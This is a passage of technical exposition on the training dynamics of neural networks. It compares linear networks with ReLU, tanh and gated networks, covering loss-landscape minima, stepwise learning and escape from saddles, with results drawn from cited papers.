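In an experiment from the same paper, the target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14 of 100 inputs. A network of 300 sigmoid units, with both layers training at once, learned the four terms one after another, with long plateaus between drops in the loss. The plateaus lasted roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, matching jumps of 1, 4, 4 and 5 inputs. The loss curve looks like stepwise learning in a linear network, where the strengths of the modes set the order. Here, however, all four terms have the same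 strength, and the order depends on how many new inputs each one requires. Linear theory correctly predicts the shape of the curve for this target, but it also predicts that the three product terms are never learned.

The general law is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for a class of targets on normally distributed inputs, using a two-layer network with smooth activations, layers trained one at a time and a modified gradient step. The conjecture excludes some exceptional choices of coefficients and assumes fresh examples, though they expect that reusing examples would reduce the number needed.

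### The theorem that linear networks have no bad minima

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that a linear network with one hidden layer and squared loss has no bad minima. It has a single minimum, if weights that compute the same map are counted as one, and all its other critical points (points where the gradient is zero) are saddles. They assumed as many outputs as inputs, no more hidden units than inputs, an invertible input covariance, and best linear predictions whose covariance has full rank and distinct eigenvalues. Later work has relaxed these conditions. Baldi and Hornik expected a rigorous extension to sigmoid units to be more difficult.

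*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proves that every local minimum is global for linear networks of any depth and any layer widths. The proof assumes that the data have no more outputs than inputs, that the input covariance and the input-target correlation have full rank, and that the eigenvalues are distinct, as before. Exclusive-or violates the rank condition because its input-target correlation is zero. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) removes the conditions on the data, provided every hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) extends the result from squared loss to any convex differentiable loss, and shows that it can fail if the loss is not differentiable.

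For a network with one hidden unit and loss ½(s − ab)², where s > 0, the gradient is zero only at the best solutions, where ab = s, and at the saddle a = b = 0. Adding a third layer makes the saddle flatter, because all second derivatives of ½(s − abc)² are zero at a = b = c = 0. Kawaguchi proved that every linear network with two or more hidden layers has saddles without any downward curvature, and that linear networks with one hidden layer have none.

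Weight decay can make the theorem fail even in a linear network. Adding (λ/2)(a² + b² + c²) to the three-layer loss makes the second derivative at zero equal to λ in every direction, so zero becomes a local minimum. For s = 1 and λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 at zero but only 0.15 at a = b = c = 1. This doesn't happen with two layers, because zero is a saddle when λ is less than s and a global minimum otherwise. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) proves more generally that bad minima can occur with three or more layers, but not with two.

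Kawaguchi also extended the theorem to ReLU networks under additional assumptions. A ReLU network's output is a sum over paths from input to output, and each path is switched on or off for each example. If the switches are random, with the same probability of being on and no dependence on the inputs or the weights, the average output is that of a deep linear network, and the theorem applies. But the ReLU solution to exclusive-or works only because its units switch on for some inputs and off for others. The independence assumption, which Kawaguchi himself describes as unrealistic, removes this dependence on the input.

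### A bad minimum, constructed

Yun and colleagues proved that the theorem fails for ReLU networks on almost any real dataset. They assume one output, distinct data points, at least two hidden units, and targets that no linear model with a constant term fits exactly.

1. Fit the data by ordinary linear regression and call the predictions ȳ(x).
2. Choose a constant c below all of these predictions.
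3. Let one hidden unit compute ReLU(ȳ(x) − c), give it an output weight of 1, and add c at the output.
4. Give every other hidden unit a constant positive input and an output weight of zero.

On every example, the input to every hidden unit is positive, so the ReLUs change nothing and the network outputs ȳ(x). These inputs stay positive after a small change in the weights, so the output is still a linear function of x plus a constant. No such function fits the data better than the regression, so the point is a local minimum.

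For exclusive-or, the regression predicts zero everywhere, and we can take c = −1. Both hidden units have zero incoming weights and a bias of 1, the output weights are 1 and 0, and the output bias is −1. As long as no hidden weight or bias moves by as much as 0.3, both units stay active on all four inputs. The output then has the form p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + q, with a loss of

½(1 + p₁² + p₂² + q²) ≥ ½

Yet the same two units can reach a loss of zero.

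The construction works for any activation with one slope for positive inputs and another for negative ones, however close the slopes are. If they are 1.001 and 1, then φ(z) + φ(−z) = 0.001|z|. With z = x₁ + x₂, output weights of 1,000 turn this into |x₁ + x₂|, which solves exclusive-or. The bad minimum also exists in the linear network, where it is a global minimum. The kink leaves its loss unchanged but makes a better solution possible at distant weights, so the minimum is no longer global.

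Networks with smooth activations can also have bad minima. Yun and colleagues found one in a network of two hidden units with tanh, sigmoid or several other activations, using the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) with targets 0, 0 and 1. This result covers only one small dataset, so it is much weaker evidence than the ReLU theorem.

### How often training gets stuck

The usual reply is that bad minima exist but wide networks seldom end up in them. This is easy to believe for the construction above. If a hidden unit's weights and bias are initialized as independent standard normal numbers, the unit is active on all four exclusive-or inputs with probability 0.108. The probability that this holds for every hidden unit is about 1% with two units and about 2 in ten billion with ten. Training could still move the network into such a region later, and there are other kinds of bad minima.

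Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often gradient descent gets stuck when a sum of n ReLU units is trained to match a sum of k ReLU units whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length one. They used the exact average loss over normally distributed inputs, so limited data and minibatch noise played no part. With n = k, 0.3% of 1,000 runs ended in a bad minimum for 6 units, 34.6% for 10 and 94% for 20. A computer-assisted proof confirmed that these were true local minima, not slow stretches of training.

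One extra unit lowered the failure rate from 34.6% to 0.1% for k = 10, but only from 93.4% to 49.1% for k = 19. Safran and Shamir found no failures in networks with two or more extra units, up to 20 units in total. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) partly explains this by proving that adding one or two units turns several families of symmetric bad minima into saddles.

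These minima are also less bad than the ones Yun and colleagues constructed. For k = 20, the average loss at these minima was 0.033, whereas the best linear function plus a constant has a loss of about 0.91. A network stuck at one of them has therefore learned most of the nonlinear part of the target.

More recent theory only partly supports the reply. In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, Boursier and Bowditch (2025) studied two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay. They proved that bad minima become a negligible fraction of all local minima once the width reaches the order of nᵈ or 2ⁿ, whichever is smaller, for n examples with d inputs. For 100 examples with ten inputs each, that is 10²⁰ units. They also showed that training from small weights can still end in a bad minimum at such widths. Small starting weights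 produce the rich regime and stepwise learning, so the reply has the weakest support where results from linear networks are most interesting.

Simon and colleagues note that neural networks optimize better than classical theory can guarantee. The linear theorem may not explain this for ReLU networks, which could train well for a different reason than linear networks do. The theorem holds even for narrow linear networks, while ReLU networks seem to need spare units.

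### Turning the activation on gradually

One way to connect the two landscapes is to mix the activation in a little at a time. Alexander (2026), in *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold*, uses

φ(z) = (1 − τ)z + τσ(z)

where σ is a smooth activation such as tanh and τ runs from 0 (linear) to 1 (fully nonlinear). The network has two layers, fixed output weights, and weight decay of strength λ on the hidden weights. At τ = 0 there are many ways of changing the hidden weights that cancel in the output, and only weight decay resists them, so the smallest curvature at the minimum is exactly λ. Alexander follows this minimum as τ increases and looks for the point where the smallest curvature reaches zero and the minimum turns into a saddle.

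In simulations with five inputs, tanh and λ = 0.004, this happened at τ = 0.37 for 3 hidden units, 0.72 for 10 and 0.99 for 15. It never happened with 20 or more units. Without weight decay, the landscape can change as soon as τ rises above zero. Alexander's smallest example has one input and two hidden units whose outputs are added. The linear loss depends only on w₁ + w₂, so it has a flat valley. Mixing in any amount of tanh turns the point w₁ = w₂ into a saddle with a minimum on either side.

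The simulations are more convincing than the theory. Alexander derives a formula in which the threshold grows in proportion to the width, but the proof has a gap. The curvature in any direction is the sum of three terms: the average squared first-order change in the output, a term proportional to the remaining error ŷ − y, and λ. In the directions that matter, the first-order change is zero at τ = 0, so its square can only increase. Only the error term can lower the curvature, and Alexander drops it as small. In the simulations, the threshold grew less than proportionally, by a factor of 2.7 for a fivefold increase in width. The runs with 20 or more units also contradict a corollary that a threshold always exists for tanh. Alexander used the proof assistant Lean to check only results about the linear endpoint.

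Alexander concludes that the linear picture prevails in wide networks because the minimum inherited from the linear network survives up to τ = 1. Survival is not enough to support that conclusion, because the bad minimum of Yun and colleagues is also a linear solution that survives when the activation is added. It is bad because the activation makes a better solution possible elsewhere.

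## ReLU networks that follow the equations of linear networks

At the bad minimum of Yun and colleagues, the network is linear because every hidden unit is active on every example. A ReLU network can also be linear when each unit is off for half of the examples. On symmetric data, such a network can follow the training equations of a linear network exactly, except that it trains at a different speed.

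### Splitting the activation

ReLU is the average of a linear function and the absolute value:

ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|

Take a two-layer network with one output and no bias terms, in which hidden unit i has incoming weights wᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ. It computes

f(x) = ½ Σ aᵢ(wᵢ·x) + ½ Σ aᵢ|wᵢ·x|

The first sum is linear in x, and the second is even, meaning that it has the same value at x and −x. *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2024) uses this split to show that the only odd functions such a network can express are linear. If f is odd, so that f(−x) = −f(x), its even part must be zero, which leaves only the linear part. The network therefore cannot fit x₁x₂x₃, which is odd but not linear. It can still fit exclusive-or, which is even, as ½|x₁ + x₂| − ½|x₁ − x₂|. The same argument covers leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by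 a slope α between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them with zero.

The split also shows what the network should learn on symmetric data. Suppose that for every example (x, y) the data also contain (−x, −y). The product of the even part with y or with the linear part then averages to zero, and the squared loss becomes

½E[(y − linear part)²] + ½E[(even part)²]

The even part can only increase the loss. The best network is the least-squares linear map, however nonlinear the target is.

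A third layer removes this limit. For instance, a three-layer network without biases can compute

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)) − ReLU(ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(−x₂))

which is odd but not linear. At any depth, though, doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so the network can't separate a disc around zero from the ring that surrounds it.

### The equivalence theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that under the following conditions, the two-layer network also trains like a linear one.

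- The inputs x and −x are equally common.
- The target is odd. It need not be linear.
- At the start, wᵢ = aᵢr for every hidden unit, where r is a single direction of length one. The squares of the positive outgoing weights have the same sum as the squares of the negative ones.

The third condition makes the even part cancel, so the network starts out linear. Half of its output comes from units active when r·x is positive, and the other half from units active when r·x is negative.

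Gradient flow changes wᵢ by aᵢ times the average of (y − f)x, where only the examples that activate the unit contribute. If x becomes −x, both y − f and x change sign, so their product stays the same. The two members of each pair would contribute equally, but the unit is active on only one of them. It therefore receives exactly half of the full average. Writing e for E[(y − f)x],

dwᵢ/dt = ½aᵢe, daᵢ/dt = ½wᵢ·e

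These are the equations of a linear network with an extra factor of ½. Under them, all the units turn together and all the outgoing weights scale by the same factor, so the even part keeps cancelling and the network stays linear throughout training.

If the ReLU network's starting weights are √2 times those of its linear counterpart, both networks initially compute the same function. The ReLU network at time t then computes what the linear network computes at time t/2. For leaky ReLU, the time factor is (1 + α)/2. The result for linear networks therefore carries over up to these constants.

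With whitened inputs there is a closed-form solution. Let s be the strength of the target's single mode, u the length of the network's current linear map, and c the cosine of the angle between the map and the target direction. The equations above reduce to

dc/dt = ½s(1 − c²), du/dt = u(sc − u)

The map turns toward the target at a rate that doesn't depend on its length, and c = tanh(θ), where θ = st/2 + k and tanh(k) is the initial cosine. Substituting this into the second equation gives

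u(t) = cosh²θ / [cosh²k/u₀ + t/2 + (sinh 2θ − sinh 2k)/(2s)]

If the map starts out aligned, it follows the logistic formula at half speed. For s = 3 and u₀ = 0.001, it reaches half the target at t = 2.67, compared with t = 1.33 in the linear network. If it starts at a cosine of 0.1 instead, it reaches half the target at t = 3.07.

Small random weights nearly satisfy the condition on the starting weights after a short time, so the condition is less artificial than it looks. Zhang and colleagues show that the weights first grow along one direction, and that in a wide network the positive and negative outgoing weights nearly balance. In their simulations from small random weights, the rescaled weights of the two networks differed by less than 0.3%. The theorem also holds for the logistic loss (a standard loss for classification) and with weight decay.

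The theorem does not require whitened inputs, so the two-phase learning that Watanabe and colleagues found in a linear network with one high-variance input direction should also appear in a ReLU network, at half speed, if the data are symmetric. But the theorem covers only networks with one output, whose target has a single mode, so it does not show that ReLU networks learn several modes in order of strength.

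Very narrow ReLU networks can fail to learn a linear target if their outgoing weights start with the wrong signs. In *When Both Layers Learn*, Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026) trained two ReLU units on a linear target with normally distributed inputs. Training got stuck only when both outgoing weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time. A linear network would need only one unit. When the signs differ, they prove that gradient descent from small random weights almost always learns the target exactly, given enough examples. This holds even though a finite random sample is not exactly symmetric, so learning a linear target does not require exactly symmetric data.

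Results about the loss landscape carry over less well than results about the learned function. The same two-unit network has infinitely many saddles without downward curvature, whereas linear networks with one hidden layer have none. At these saddles, both units are active on the same half of the inputs. The network fits the target there and outputs zero on the other half, where neither unit gets a gradient.

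For deeper networks, the correspondence with linear networks is only a conjecture. When Zhang and colleagues trained deep ReLU networks without biases on symmetric inputs and a linear target, the weights resembled those of deep linear networks, except that zeros replaced the negative entries in the middle layers. If the weights take exactly this form at some point in training, the network follows the deep linear equations from then on, with different constants.

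### What happens when the data are not symmetric

Real datasets are not exactly symmetric. To test the effect of a small asymmetry, Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer network on six points and shifted one of them by a distance δ from its symmetric position. The loss first followed the linear network's curve and stayed on a plateau while the network computed a nearly linear function, then fell again as the network learned a nonlinear solution. The plateau lasted for a time roughly proportional to 1/δ, and it never ended when the data were exactly symmetric.

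A common way to enlarge a dataset is to add (−x, −y) for every example (x, y). This makes the data symmetric, so a two-layer network without biases can no longer learn a nonlinear task that it might have learned from the original examples.

Zhang and colleagues warn that some results credited to ReLU networks are really results about linear networks. In 2021, Lyu and colleagues proved that two-layer leaky ReLU networks without biases converge to the linear classifier with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example. Their data were linearly separable and included a mirrored copy of each example. Under these conditions the network trains like a linear one, and theorists already knew that linear networks converge to this classifier. In an earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues had observed that ReLU networks learned a linear target about half as fast as linear networks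 when the inputs were normally distributed around zero. The theorem gives an exact factor of two.

The warning also applies to experiments that test linear theory. A convenient setup uses inputs drawn from a normal distribution centered at zero, a linear target and no biases. In this setup, a wide two-layer ReLU network started from small weights is guaranteed to agree with the linear formulas, so the agreement is not evidence about networks trained on images or text.

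### What bias terms change

A bias term is equivalent to a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. This input breaks the symmetry, because the opposite of (x, 1) is (−x, −1), which never occurs in the data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that bias terms are important for learning nonlinear tasks, and suggest that networks with biases may behave in more complicated ways.

*Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reports an apparently opposite result. In its experiments in the rich regime, adding bias terms made ReLU networks train more like linear models. On nonlinear problems, the hidden representations resembled those of a linear network early in training, but the two networks later diverged. Biases also strengthened the preference for simple functions and produced an early linear phase in image classification.

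These findings mostly concern different stages of training. Biases let a network express more functions in the end but can still make its first steps more linear. The two views conflict if "more complicated" refers to early training, in which case the experiments support the linear view.

Part of the explanation may be that biases help a network learn the average target first. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, solved a two-layer linear network with biases in its hidden layer. The task was hierarchical, like the one with the canary and the salmon, and each item had its own one-hot input. One mode of this task, the constant mode, gives every item the average of the targets as its output. The bias acts as an extra input shared by all the items, so it strengthens this mode even if the bias starts at zero.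 With N one-hot inputs, the strength increases by a factor of √(N + 1), or 3 for eight items, and the network learns the constant mode that much faster.

Rubruck and colleagues found the same early phase in convolutional networks trained on digits and photographs. Early in training, these networks gave nearly the same output for every image, close to the average target. Biases are not always necessary for this, since correlations among the inputs can have the same effect.

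In a ReLU network, learning the average through the hidden biases could also keep the units active. If the average target is positive, the early gradient raises the biases of units with positive outgoing weights. Once a unit's bias is twice the length of its weight vector, the unit is active on about 98% of whitened, normally distributed inputs, so it is almost linear. This is an inference from the linear theory. If it is correct, subtracting the average from the targets would weaken the early match with linear networks. The position of the biases should also matter, because an output bias can learn the average before the hidden biases have grown much. As Nam and colleagues point out, an output bias approaches its target exponentially because its equation has no other layer's weights as a factor.

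### Gated deep linear networks

On other datasets, a ReLU network can behave like several linear networks at once. Zhang and colleagues found that when all the inputs are perpendicular to each other, a two-layer network without biases trains like two linear networks, one learning the positively labeled examples and the other the negatively labeled ones. On exclusive-or, it trains like four linear networks, one per example. The loss falls in steps, and the same three authors proposed a more general theory of these steps in 2026.

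*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) introduced a model for such cases, the gated deep linear network. A ReLU unit multiplies its input sum by 1 when the sum is positive and by 0 otherwise. In a gated network, a separate number g, called a gate, replaces this multiplier. The theorist chooses the gates for every example in advance, and training changes only the weights.

Consider a two-layer network made of several parallel paths, each with its own weight matrices W₁(p) and W₂(p). Its output is the sum of g_p(x)W₂(p)W₁(p)x over all paths p. The data enter the training equations only through two kinds of average:

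M(p) = E[g_p yxᵀ], C(q, p) = E[g_q g_p xxᵀ]

The first is the correlation between inputs and targets on the examples that switch path p on. The second measures how much paths q and p overlap. Gradient flow gives

dW₁(p)/dt = W₂(p)ᵀ [M(p) − Σ W₂(q)W₁(q)C(q, p)], summed over all paths q,

and a matching equation for W₂(p). Apart from the averages, these are the equations of a linear network. If two paths are never active together, C(q, p) is zero and they train independently. If the averages also share their singular directions and the weights align with them, each mode of such a path obeys

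dw/dt = 2w(s − dw)

where s is the mode's strength in M(p), and d is the average square of the input along its direction, counting only the examples that switch the path on.

Exclusive-or needs four paths, each active on one example. The input-target correlation over all four examples is zero, but the path active only on (1, 1) has M(p) = ¼(1, 1), with strength s = 0.354, and d = ½. Starting from 0.001, this path reaches half its final strength at t = 9.3. The other three paths do the same, and together they solve the task. Saxe and colleagues compared this solution with ten runs of a ReLU network with 128 hidden units, started from small weights. The loss curves nearly coincided, and the ReLU units had divided into four groups, one per example.

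### Paths that race

Several gating patterns can often solve the same task. If a network contains paths with more than one of these patterns, growth in one path leaves less error to drive the others. Suppose two paths can learn a mode of strength 1, both start at 0.001, and the first grows twice as fast in proportion to its size. The faster path's growth factor is then always the square of the slower path's. By the time their sum reaches 1, the faster path supplies 0.97 and the slower one 0.03, and the slower path stops growing because no error remains.

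A weight matrix that belongs to many active paths learns faster, because each path contributes to its gradient. Saxe and colleagues studied a network that must connect any of ten kinds of input to any of ten kinds of output, a total of 100 routes. The network could use a separate hidden layer for each route or a shared one for all of them. According to their equations, sharing multiplies the learning rate of the hidden weights by 100 and that of the input and output weights by 10, so the network learns the shared solution first. This solution also works on routes that never appeared in training, because it maps every kind of input to the same hidden representation.

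In simulations, networks reliably generalized to unseen routes only if the starting weights were small and training covered at least about 40% of the routes. The same held for routes built from rotated and permuted images. However, these networks had hand-set gates, so the experiments tested the theory on more realistic data but not on ordinary ReLU networks.

### The gates that ReLU networks learn

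In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) looked for a gated linear network that produces the same output as a given ReLU network at every moment of training. One always exists, since you can copy the on-off state of every ReLU unit into a gate, but that explains nothing by itself. Such a network is useful only when a few gating patterns are enough to reproduce the output.

Their simplest task adds a third input to exclusive-or. This input is +Δ for one class and −Δ for the other, so a linear classifier can separate the classes whenever Δ is above zero. They compared a gating pattern that has a path for each class with one that has a path for each example. The mode strengths are Δ/2 and ¼√(2 + Δ²) respectively, and the pattern with the larger strength learns faster.

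| Δ | Strength, one path per class | Strength, one path per example | Faster pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | per example |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | per example |
| 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 | equal |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | per class |

The two patterns are equally fast at Δ = √(2/3), about 0.82. In simulations, ReLU networks followed whichever pattern was faster. Below Δ ≈ 0.82, they learned a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would have worked. The corresponding linear network would learn a linear boundary at every Δ above zero, so it doesn't predict what the ReLU network learns when Δ is small.

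A larger task asks for the properties of eight items in three contexts. Some properties hold in every context and others in only one. The ReLU network matched a gated network with one path that was always active and three more that were each active in two of the three contexts. It did not develop any units specific to one context, although a person designing the network might give each context its own group of units. With four and five contexts, each additional path was active in all contexts but one.

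Jarvis and colleagues explain this by the race between paths, in which a path that is active on more of the data usually has stronger correlations to learn from. They prove that no other gating pattern reproduces the ReLU network's loss curve on this task, apart from symmetries such as renumbering the units. The last step of the proof, however, compares the two remaining candidates by simulation, where the one that used single-context paths learned more slowly.

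The agreement was looser with a second hidden layer. The first hidden layer stayed active on every example, so it acted as a linear layer, while the second did the gating. Across 100 runs, the drops in the loss came at different times because the weights no longer aligned early and consistently with the modes. The typical curves of the ReLU and gated networks still agreed closely.

### Where the gates come from

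Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of exclusive-or "does not provide a mechanism to select the gating structure". The race partly addresses this by predicting which of several patterns will win. But someone first has to propose the patterns, and a less regular task may have far too many to compare.

Jarvis and colleagues can recover the gates from a trained ReLU network. They record which examples activate each hidden unit at many points during several training runs, then group units with similar records. On the three-context task, four groups reproduced the correct pattern. But this method requires training the ReLU network first, so it can explain a run but not predict one. It also works poorly if units change their gating during training, and a description with very many paths would be as hard to understand as the original network.

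The difficulty is that the same weights determine both what a ReLU unit passes on and when it is active. As the weights turn toward the examples that activate the unit, the set of active examples can change, and with it the averages M(p) and C(q, p) that drive further learning. A gated linear network removes this feedback by fixing the gates, or at least by taking their changes as given.

The feedback can weaken as a network gets wider. Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, trained only the hidden biases and kept all the weights at their random starting values. As long as no unit switches on or off for any example, training is a linear least-squares problem with the on-off patterns as features. They show that the fraction of units that switch shrinks to zero as the network gets wider. This makes wide networks solvable, but their gates are the ones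 that the random starting weights produced. The model is linear in its trainable parameters, like a linearized network, so it doesn't explain how new gates form in the rich regime.

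## Stepwise learning from small weights when activations are present

Stepwise learning is the best-known prediction of the linear theory. With activations, the prediction is less reliable for the later stages than for the first. A network with a smooth activation such as tanh is nearly linear during the first plateau because all its weights are still small. By the second plateau, some of the weights have grown, so the network may no longer be close to linear.

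### The balance law with activations

In a linear network, gradient flow keeps the difference in size between neighbouring layers constant, so layers that start small grow together. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) derives what replaces this law when the network has activations.

Let ‖W‖² be the sum of a layer's squared weights, and suppose we multiply those weights by 1 + c, where c is tiny. Under gradient flow, ‖W‖² grows at twice the rate at which the loss would fall as c increases. To compare two neighbouring layers, we consider a hidden unit between them with input sum z and output φ(z).

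- Enlarging the later layer multiplies the unit's output by 1 + c, which adds cφ(z).
- Enlarging the earlier layer multiplies z by 1 + c, which adds czφ′(z) to the output.

The two layers therefore grow at different rates only if zφ′(z) differs from φ(z). Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the output of unit i. Then

d/dt (‖W_{ℓ+1}‖² − ‖W_ℓ‖²) = 2E[Σ gᵢ(zᵢφ′(zᵢ) − φ(zᵢ))], summed over the units between the two layers.

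The identity holds at any depth and for any differentiable loss. For a linear unit, zφ′(z) − φ(z) is zero. For tanh it is about −(2/3)z³ when z is small, which gives −0.0007 at z = 0.1. At z = 1 the exact value is −0.34, or 45% of the unit's output. SiLU, the activation z/(1 + e^(−z)), departs from balance at smaller z because its first nonlinear term is quadratic. At z = 0.1 the difference is 0.0025, about 5% of the output.

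ReLU is not linear but also gives zero, so the total sizes of neighbouring layers stay balanced. The full matrix law does not hold, because its version for activations depends on φ′(zᵢ)zⱼ − φ(zⱼ) for every pair of units i and j. For ReLU this is zero when i = j, which balances the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit separately, but it is nonzero on any example that activates only one of the two units.

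### When a tanh unit stops being linear

A network with one tanh unit shows how the departure from balance builds up. Let the output be a·tanh(bx), let the input be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the target be y = x. Gradient flow gives

da/dt = (1 − w) tanh(b), db/dt = (1 − w) a/cosh²(b)

where w = a·tanh(b) is the strength learned so far. These equations conserve a² − sinh²(b), while the linear network conserves a² − b². The two laws nearly coincide for small b and separate as b grows. The table follows a run that starts with a = sinh(b) and w = 0.001, next to a balanced linear network with the same starting strength.

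| Strength learned | b | a | a² − b² | Time, tanh | Time, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00003 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.003 | 2.41 | 2.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 3.84 | 3.45 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.39 | 5.95 | 4.55 |

The tanh network learns a tenth of the target 2% late and nine tenths 31% late. The outgoing weight a also grows faster than b, because tanh flattens out and weakens the gradient that reaches b.

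A network's width affects when it leaves the nearly linear range. If 100 identical units shared this target, each would only have to reach a strength of 0.01, as in the first row, and the network would stay almost linear throughout training. A wide tanh network can therefore fit a linear target while staying in the nearly linear range, but it has to leave that range to fit a nonlinear target.

### The length of the first plateau

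How long a network stays near zero depends on how many of its layers start small. Take a linear chain with one unit per layer, in which the first r weights start at ε and the remaining weights have a product κ of ordinary size. The remaining weights barely move at first, so κ is nearly constant. If v is the common size of the small weights and the input has variance 1, gradient flow gives

dv/dt = κv^(r−1)(Γ − κvʳ), with Γ = E[yx]

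While v is small, the growth rate is close to κΓv^(r−1). The time that v takes to rise from ε to a threshold q is then

- (q − ε)/(κΓ) for r = 1,
- ln(q/ε)/(κΓ) for r = 2,
- (ε^(−(r−2)) − q^(−(r−2)))/((r − 2)κΓ) for r ≥ 3.

With κΓ = 1 and q = 0.1, the times are as follows.

| Small layers r | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
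| 3 | 90 | 990 | 9,990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 | about 50 million |

With two small layers, each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so growth is exponential and starting ten times smaller adds only 2.3 units of time. With three or more small layers, the growth rate is multiplied by further small weights, so starting ten times smaller multiplies the waiting time by ten or more. When all the layers in the network start small, this happens because the saddle at zero is flatter with three or more layers than with two.

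Rawal and DeWeese prove the same law for networks with smooth activations, up to a constant factor. As ε shrinks, the time of the first escape stays constant for r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as ε^(−(r−2)) for r ≥ 3. The number of small layers determines the power of ε, while total depth, width and the choice of activation change only the constant. When the target varies, the time is proportional to 1/Γ, where Γ is now the length of the vector E[yx], as long as the other properties of the problem stay within fixed bounds.

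The proof tracks how strongly the first layer responds to the direction E[yx] and how much the network's output overlaps with the linear part of the target. Each quantity makes the other grow. Because the layers stay nearly balanced, the other small layers grow along with the first. Tanh disturbs this balance only at third order in z, and the other allowed activations do so at second order or higher, so the error stays negligible until the network has escaped.

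The theorem has several conditions.

- The network has one output, and it trains by gradient flow on the squared loss.
- The activation is smooth, with φ(0) = 0 and a positive slope at zero. This includes tanh, SiLU and GELU (a similar smooth activation) but excludes ReLU.
- The starting network already has a small positive overlap with the target, of order εʳ.
- The inputs have mean zero, and E[yx] is not zero.

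The last condition excludes targets such as exclusive-or, for which higher-order terms drive the escape and the escape time follows a different law. Even when the condition holds, the first escape may reduce the loss only a little. For the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, growth along the linear direction can remove at most a quarter of the loss, since only one of the four equally weighted terms is linear.

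### How well the escape law predicts experiments

Rawal and DeWeese tested the law on tanh networks with r = 1 to 6 small layers. For each r, they fitted the unknown constant to the run with the smallest ε and then closely predicted the escape times for the other values of ε. They repeated the test with GELU and SiLU at r = 4. The constant changed by about 1% when ε rose from 0.12 to 0.27 of the escape threshold, and by nearly 10% when ε reached 0.6 of it. The deviations were almost the same for all three activations.

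They also tested whether Γ is the right measure of signal. Two features of the target can partly cancel, because E[yx] is a sum of vectors. With whitened inputs and two equally strong features, the sum has length √2 (in units of one feature's contribution) if their directions are perpendicular, but length 1 if they are 120 degrees apart. The wait should therefore be 1.41 times as long in the second case. Across 18 conditions, predictions from Γ were off by 0.8% on average, and predictions from the sum of the separate strengths by 49%.

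On images of handwritten digits and small photographs, they computed Γ directly from the training data. A constant set using one run on the digits predicted the escape times for other targets, other starting scales and the photographs. The predictions also held for gradient descent with finite steps and for SGD. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since they varied its supposed causes and checked the size of the response. But the starting weights were deliberately small, so the tests provide little evidence about networks with ordinary starting weights, which may have no such plateau.

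### Several features, one escape

A linear network with several modes leaves zero in stages, strongest mode first. Rawal and DeWeese find something different for a target with several nonlinear features:

y = β₁φ(v₁·x) + β₂φ(v₂·x) + …

The network leaves the saddle once, with all the features growing together. If the inputs are whitened and the directions v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, the network's overlaps with the first two features keep the ratio β₁ to β₂ throughout the escape. For example, if β₁ = 3 and β₂ = 1, the overlap with the weaker feature stays at about a third of the overlap with the stronger one.

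The difference comes from the single output. E[yx] is one vector however many features there are, and a map to one output has only one mode. For strengths 3 and 1, E[yx] points along 3v₁ + v₂. The weights of the corresponding linear network would also leave zero once, in the same direction. If the two features went to separate outputs, the correlation would be a matrix with two modes, and a linear network would learn them one after the other. Rawal and DeWeese point this out and leave networks with several outputs as an open question.

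So their result doesn't show that activations eliminate stages. It also covers only the linear part of each feature. The remainder, such as the difference between tanh(z) and its best linear fit, may produce separate stages later.

### What each stage adds

Zhang, Saxe and Latham, who proved the half-speed theorem for bias-free ReLU networks, give a broader account of later stages in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025). They treat a layer as a sum of interchangeable units. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small set of weights that the network applies at every position of an image), or an attention head (the part of a transformer that moves information between positions). They call a solution simple if a network with few units can express it. Each stage adds one to the rank of a linear network (one more mode),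 a kink to a ReLU network, a kernel to a convolutional network, and a head to an attention network.

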